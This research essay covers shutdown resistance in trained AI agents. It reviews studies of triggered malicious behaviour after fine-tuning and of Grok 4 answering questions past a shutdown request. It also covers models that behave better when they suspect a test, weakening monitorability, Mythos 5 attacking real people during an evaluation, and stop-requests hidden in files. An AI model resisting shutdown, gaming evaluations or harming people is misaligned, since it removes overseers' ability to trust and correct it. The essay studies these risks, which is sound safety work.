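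The persona experiment also shows, almost directly, how training selects a mapping. The models had the same training examples and differed only in the random seed, yet the prompt about being funny brought out the persona in 90% of one model's answers and in none of another's. When the models were trained with a different inoculation prompt, no model showed the persona except under system prompts very close to the one used in training.

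### Does more or different training help?

Adding good examples to the training data did more to hide malicious behavior than to remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. The rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. With the same prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave malicious answers 22% of the time. The trigger can also be a topic. After training on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, GPT-4o gave harmless answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were malicious.

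Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better. It lowered GPT-4o's rate under the Python prompt to 0.41%, still ten times the rate without the prompt. This resembles the earlier finding about goal inputs, where extra training does little to narrow down the candidate mappings unless it covers cases where they differ.

In standard reinforcement learning, unlike in most of these experiments, the model learns from its own outputs. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write confident wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on a filtered set of 6,000 of them. The trained model gave no malicious answers under a harmless variant of the instruction or under one with the opposite meaning. Under the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were malicious, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another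 model's answers. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning may therefore make behaviour depend more on the training instruction than imitation does, at least in some models.

These experiments suggest that a model trained to accept shutdown could learn to respond to the form of the request, and then behave differently when operators phrase it another way. However, none of the experiments involved an off switch.

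### Telling a model to allow shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models to allow a shutdown while they still had questions to answer. Thorstad explains that a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Grok 4 resisted about two-thirds of the time, even after the researchers made clear that it should allow a shutdown that interrupted its work. When they told it that this instruction took priority over any other, it resisted only about one time in fifty. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

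These results are evidence against the models having a random objective unrelated to the instruction, because a model with such an objective would almost always keep itself running, however the researchers worded the request. But the theorem makes no firm prediction here, because these models had already learned to follow a great many instructions.

Ambiguous instructions are the simplest alternative to power-seeking as an explanation for shutdown resistance. A model told to answer a series of questions and to allow a shutdown may assume that the shutdown can wait until it has finished. The clarified instruction ruled out that reading, and Grok 4 still resisted most of the time. It could still have been unsure which instruction took priority, but the final wording made that clear.

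A strong push to finish the task would also explain the pattern. Developers reward models for completing work, so a model might keep going even if it doesn't value staying on for its own sake. Conitzer warns of the same risk in training a system to complete every objective.

A model with a real preference for staying on might still give way to a change of wording, as the residual-reward example shows. Suppose obeying the request is worth w instead of 1, with the same three rooms, γ = 0.9 and residuals between 0 and 1. The agent obeys if no room's residual is above (w + x)/10, where x is its residual for being off.

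| Value of obeying, w | How often the agent resists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 6.4 | 67% |
| 9.6 | 2% |

Wording that made obedience worth 50% more would therefore produce a drop as large as Grok 4's. An unfinished task could play the same role as the most attractive room, so the two explanations predict the same drop. Their predictions differ when the model has no task left to finish, because it would then resist shutdown only if it had a residual reward for running.

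Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when resisting would lead to existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues' tests bear on the first claim. A model's continuing to answer questions is weak evidence for the second, especially if the model doesn't know why anyone wants it to stop.

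### When a model suspects a test

A model may also accept shutdown because it thinks it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes two motives a model could have for behaving better in a test, which are to improve its chances of deployment and to avoid further training that would change its values. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies this to shutdown and warns that a model could appear cooperative in testing but resist once deployed. A goal mapping can depend on whether the situation looks like a test, so a mapping that obeys requests to stop only when it does would be consistent with a perfect test record.

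Recent models often look for that feature. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) on 2 December 2026. The report finds that many properties that help monitors catch an AI agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. These monitors are often other AI models that read the agent's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

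In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. But a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it has worked out. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do that may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had already found that its earlier Mythos 5 did not always mention when it recognised one.

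Anthropic's November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

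cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The 43% could include choices that made the model look better, choices that made it look worse and choices that had nothing to do with safety.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, the line did not change the task, so for Fable 5.2 it seems to have worked as part of the goal input.

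A model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken the evidence from a shutdown test. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to always accept shutdown or to resist a quarter of the time in real use, and the model then accepts shutdown in all 20 trials. If the resisting kind of model always accepts when it suspects a test, the strength of this evidence depends on how often it suspects one.

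| Share of trials in which suspicion makes the model accept | Chance that a resisting model passes all 20 | Observer's remaining probability that it resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 43% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 96% | 82% | 45% |

The last two rows use the figures for Mythos 5.2, but neither figure measures this share. The 96% includes episodes in which the model only wondered, and the 43% comes from audits that covered many kinds of choice. If the share were 96%, the observer would need about 300 trials to learn as much as from 20 trials at 43%. If it were 100%, no number of trials would help. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw so much awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

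Resistance in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

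## How could the predictions be tested?

The predictions are useful only if the objectives behind them are probable in trained agents and predictive of new behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar took these two requirements from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and tried to meet them with a proof. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their result as "analytic, not experimental". It also mentions POWERplay, software that measures power-seeking incentives in small simulated worlds. These measurements can show which states leave an agent more options, but not which goals training produces.

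Both requirements also apply to goal mappings. Every trained agent has some training-compatible mapping, so training compatibility is trivially probable, but it predicts nothing by itself. The intended mapping predicts what an agent will do under every goal input, including untried ones, but training may not produce it.

A common rule, such as reading every input by colour, could meet both requirements, and an observer can test for one in two steps. The observer first tests whether one objective explains how the agent acts in many rooms when told "red key". If the agent seems to go by colour, the observer then predicts that it will go to a blue object when told "blue ball", and checks whether it does. An agent that passes the first test but fails the second has an objective for each input but no common rule, so its behaviour under one input is a poor predictor of its behaviour under others.

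### Does the agent have an objective?

The first step needs a measure of how well an objective explains behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either side. For each level of success the mouse could have, the method takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse's choices than a coin toss does. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores

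0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

and a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent seeks an off switch or avoids it.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a goal-conditioned agent's objective must be allowed to depend on the instruction. Suppose an agent hears "left" or "right" equally often and always obeys. If its objective can depend only on where it ends up, the agent scores 0, because it ends up on each side half the time. If the objective can also depend on the instruction, the agent scores 0.69. A tester who left the instruction out of the objective would wrongly conclude that this agent had no goal.

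The measure can also give a wrong goal a higher score than the true one. In a 4-by-10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues scored agents that acted optimally for a reward on one or more goal squares. As they added goal squares, the task became easier and the score for the true reward fell. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed higher because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one explained their behaviour better.

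*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In a maze with no cheese, for example, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. The paper also asks how a tester could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more detailed version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what an agent's goal is, but it is less of a problem for predictions about shutdown, because a tester can count how many agents shut down without deciding what any of them wants.

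Limited skill is harder to control for, because an agent may shut down by mistake. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in text grids. It made more bad moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. The method in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for limited skill by estimating an agent's abilities, then comparing its behaviour with the best that those abilities permit. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations and recovered a rough map of its own position and the goal's, as the model represented them. A tester could use such a map to check whether an agent that walked into an off switch had represented the switch as being there.

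### What can an observer rule out?

So far, the observer has not known the agent's goal, but the agent has always known exactly what its actions do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), the observer knows the agent's goal but not its *world model*, the beliefs about cause and effect that guide its decisions. The observer watches the agent in one environment and sees how each decision turns out, and then the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its world model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment.

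After the change, the observer can rule out a decision if it is not the best one under any world model that fits the record. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Treatment 0 works for half of these patients and treatment 1 works for all of them. The system then has to treat people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure into that range.

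The drug changes nothing for the original 40%. For the other 60%, the record doesn't show how either treatment works with blood pressure in that range, so one world model might predict that a treatment works for all of them and another that it works for none.

| | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Treatment 1's worst-case advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Treatment 0's worst-case advantage over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one's worst-case advantage were above 0, so the observer can't rule out either, even though the system's goal is known exactly.

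Theorem 1 gives the general condition. Let z be the value that the change imposes, c any other information the agent has about the case, and Y the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. For each decision d, the lowest and highest values are

low(d) = E[Y | c, z, d] × P(c, z | d) / N(d)

high(d) = (E[Y | c, z, d] × P(c, z | d) + 1 − P(z | d)) / N(d)

where N(d) = P(c, z | d) + 1 − P(z | d), and the probabilities are those in training. The observer can rule out a decision d′ if and only if low(d) is greater than high(d′) for some other decision d. In other words, some alternative has to be better even when the missing cases go as badly as possible for it and as well as possible for d′.

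The result depends heavily on how often z occurred in training. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the training patients had blood pressure in that range. As that share falls towards 0, both worst-case advantages approach −1 and the record becomes useless. An off switch that never appeared in training is close to this extreme.

More training environments can narrow the range, while a vague change widens it. If the agent learns that the causes of some variable have changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision. They also relax their assumptions about the agent's beliefs and utility:

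| What the observer assumes | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about training, known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs that may be off by up to 0.1, known utility | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Correct beliefs, proxy utility that usually agrees | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Correct beliefs, unknown utility | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the system uses its own definition of health. When the measured outcome is good, the outcome under the system's definition is also good with probability at least 0.9, which gives a bound of 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1. In the last row, the observer knows nothing about how the two outcomes are related. An observer is in much the same position when an agent with an unrestricted goal mapping receives a new goal input.

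### Mistaken beliefs and unintended goals

An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs has to consider every combination of goal mapping and world model that makes the training behaviour optimal. Allowing more world models can only add to the behaviour the observer has to consider possible.

The earlier setting with three rooms shows how much beliefs can matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth ten times its reward, and the agent accepts shutdown for 0.025% of random goals. Now suppose the agent believes that each step in a room carries a 10% chance of a breakdown, after which it would get no more reward. Staying is then worth only

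1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.3

times the room's reward, and the agent accepts shutdown for 0.17% of goals, about seven times as many. If it believes that a breakdown is certain after the first step, the figure is 25%. The distribution of goals is the same in all three cases, and so is the real building.

Beliefs can also explain behaviour that looks like an unintended goal. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. Their model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. The model may have had a residual interest in keys or believed it needed one.

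The same doubt affects the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues. Thorstad reports that DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining that the way to shut down was to keep requesting the next task. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them had the same effect, although a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more. These results suggest that some of the original resistance came from the models' confusion about what they were supposed to do.

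An agent's behaviour can reveal its beliefs to an observer who knows its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for goal-conditioned agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. The observer offers the agent two incompatible ways to succeed, and the agent's first action indicates which is more likely to work. Repeating this with different pairs gives an estimate of how the environment behaves. If the agent performs optimally on goals with up to 51 stages, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 10 percentage points. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to random behaviour and to agents that see only part of their environment.

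This doesn't remove the ambiguity in a goal mapping, because the method assumes the agent pursues the goals it receives. If the agent took "red key" to mean anything red, the observer would draw the wrong conclusions about its beliefs. Richens and colleagues also assume that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out a permanent off switch. An experiment on shutdown therefore needs another way to make sure agents know what the switch does.

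### Four hypotheses

The table compares what four kinds of mapping predict. In each case, there are three rooms where the agent can stay forever, rewards are never negative, and being off gives a reward at most once. In every row except the third, the agent must stay on to achieve the named goal. In the first row, the new state is cut off from the training states.

| Test | Intended mapping | Uniform draw | Correlated feature | Ignored input |
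|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained goal in a new state | All agents stay on | At least 75% stay on | Agents stay on unless only the switch has the feature | At least 75% stay on |
| New goal in a familiar state | All stay on | At least 75% stay on | Agents stay on unless only the switch has the feature | Agents act as they did in training |
| Instruction to stop | All shut down | At least 75% stay on | Depends on the feature they link to "stop" | Agents act as they do under any other input |
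| More recurrent states | No change | Minimum rises, to 91% with ten rooms | Matters only if a new room has the feature | Minimum rises in new states |
| Higher discount factor | No change | Minimum rises if more rooms count | Matters only if the switch and a room both have the feature | Minimum rises in new states if more rooms count |

The uniform draw here is over unrestricted mappings. Its predictions for new goals apply to the instruction to stop only if agents never received that instruction in training.

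Again, the instruction to stop separates the intended mapping from the uniform draw far better than the first two rows do. A tester can check whether agents follow a correlated feature by giving the switch the same colour as the named object and seeing whether more agents shut down. To check whether an agent ignores its instruction, the tester can change only the instruction and keep the agent in the same place.

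A higher discount factor may affect agents even when it doesn't change the minimum for staying on. In the earlier example with uniform rewards, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 made shutdown over 100 times rarer, although the minimum was 75% in both cases.

### An experiment with 30 agents

A small experiment could test most of these predictions. Each agent would have a planner with a correct map of its surroundings and a network that assigns a reward of 0 or more to every state under every goal input. Training would adjust only the network, until the planner always took a shortest route to the named target. Because the planner fixes the agents' skill and beliefs, any difference between agents must come from their learned rewards.

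Each goal input would be a list of numbers describing a target state. Researchers could then describe the off state in the same format, giving the agents a new instruction they might interpret correctly.

The researchers would train the agents in buildings with no off switch, then move each agent to a building from which it couldn't return. There, one action would shut it down permanently and the others would lead to rooms where it could stay. The researchers could repeat the test with 1, 3 and 100 rooms and with several discount factors. To test new goals in familiar states, they would need a second group of agents trained in buildings with an off switch.

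The researchers should also vary the number of training goals, for example by training separate groups of agents on 1, 5 and 25 goals. If each agent's goal mapping were drawn uniformly from unrestricted mappings, the number of training goals would make no difference to how agents treat new inputs. If agents trained on 25 goals obeyed the instruction to stop more often than agents trained on 5, they would probably have learned something about how inputs correspond to states.

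The sample size is the number of trained agents, because the theorem concerns the share of learned goals that lead to shutdown, and each agent provides one learned goal. Every agent has to start from its own random weights and see its own random selection of training episodes. Running the same agent a hundred times measures its behavior more precisely but adds no information about what training tends to produce. If each of 30 agents made the same choice in all 100 of its episodes, treating the 3,000 episodes as independent would make the margin of error look ten times smaller than it is. Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, so their data can't show how often a given history leads to each goal.

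With three rooms, the theorem requires at least 75% of agents to avoid shutdown. Researchers could decide in advance to count the result against the prediction if 18 or fewer of 30 agents avoid shutdown.

- If the true share is 75%, they will see such a result about 5% of the time.
- If the true share is 50%, they will see it about 90% of the time.

About 30 agents are therefore enough to distinguish 75% from 50%, but distinguishing 75% from 70% with the same error rates would take nearly 700. That is still feasible in a gridworld, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 maze agents.

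Only a rate of shutdown avoidance below 75% would count against the theorem, because 75% is the minimum it predicts. A result of 30 out of 30 would be consistent with both the theorem and the intended mapping, so it would be weak evidence for a uniform draw. Even a low rate might not contradict the theorem, which counts indifferent agents as avoiding shutdown. An agent that values the switch and the best room equally might press the switch. In this design, the researchers can identify indifferent agents by reading their rewards. With ordinary agents, they could run each one several times and look for choices that vary in the same situation.

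A low rate would show that at least one assumption had failed. It would most likely be the assumption that goals favouring shutdown are no more probable than their swapped versions, since the design guarantees most of the others.

Experimenters could give the same 30 agents a choice of 100 rooms to test whether adding alternatives makes shutdown less likely. Under the theorem, at most 1 agent in 101 would then accept shutdown. In an earlier example, a bias towards simple goals kept the share at 1 in 9 no matter how many rooms there were. Two or more of the 30 agents would accept shutdown in at most 4% of experiments if the theorem's limit holds, compared with 86% if the share is 1 in 9.

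Giving each agent five new goals as inputs would show whether its objectives are linked. Suppose the agents accept shutdown in a quarter of all decisions. If each agent's five objectives are independent, about 7 of the 30 agents will never accept it. If the agents ignore their inputs, 22 or 23 will never accept it and the rest always will. The average is the same in both cases, so the researchers would have to report results for each agent.

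The main weakness of this design is that it gives every agent a reward function, so it can test whether learned goals predict shutdown but not whether ordinary networks have such goals. Another group of agents could choose actions directly, without a planner. They would have no way of knowing what an unfamiliar switch does, so a low rate of avoidance could reflect ignorance.

### What larger systems would leave untested

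Results from small agents would apply to only one type of network and one set of buildings. The bias towards or against shutdown could be quite different in a system trained on millions of documents that mention off switches. Repeating the experiment with such systems would be very expensive, because each independent sample requires a complete training run. Fine-tuning 30 copies of one pretrained model would be cheaper, but would sample the effects of fine-tuning 30 times and those of pretraining only once.

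In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding agents at work and asked seven language models to continue from there. They ran 63,000 tests, varying the task and the wording and timing of the requests. Their confidence intervals describe how much the results would vary with different tasks. But for a claim about what training tends to produce, the sample is seven models, which probably share a good deal of training data.

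Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on command-line tasks. As with the tests by Schlatter and colleagues, these low rates are evidence against random objectives but do little to test the theorem, because "stop" is hardly a new goal input for these models. Some models may also have suspected that they were being tested.

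Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures, which are more informative about the models' goal mappings. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 complied with every signed request but failed to comply with 23% of unsigned ones. The researchers then hid requests to stop in files and database results that the models read while working. The correct response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

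A model that stops whenever it reads something like a request to stop has learned a feature that only correlates with genuine requests, yet it would score perfectly on a test that contained no other kind. The models had no signature to check in the hidden-request tests, so Gemini's result doesn't show that it would make the same mistake if it could verify the source. To find out, researchers would have to mix genuine and hidden requests in a single test and let the models check the source of each.
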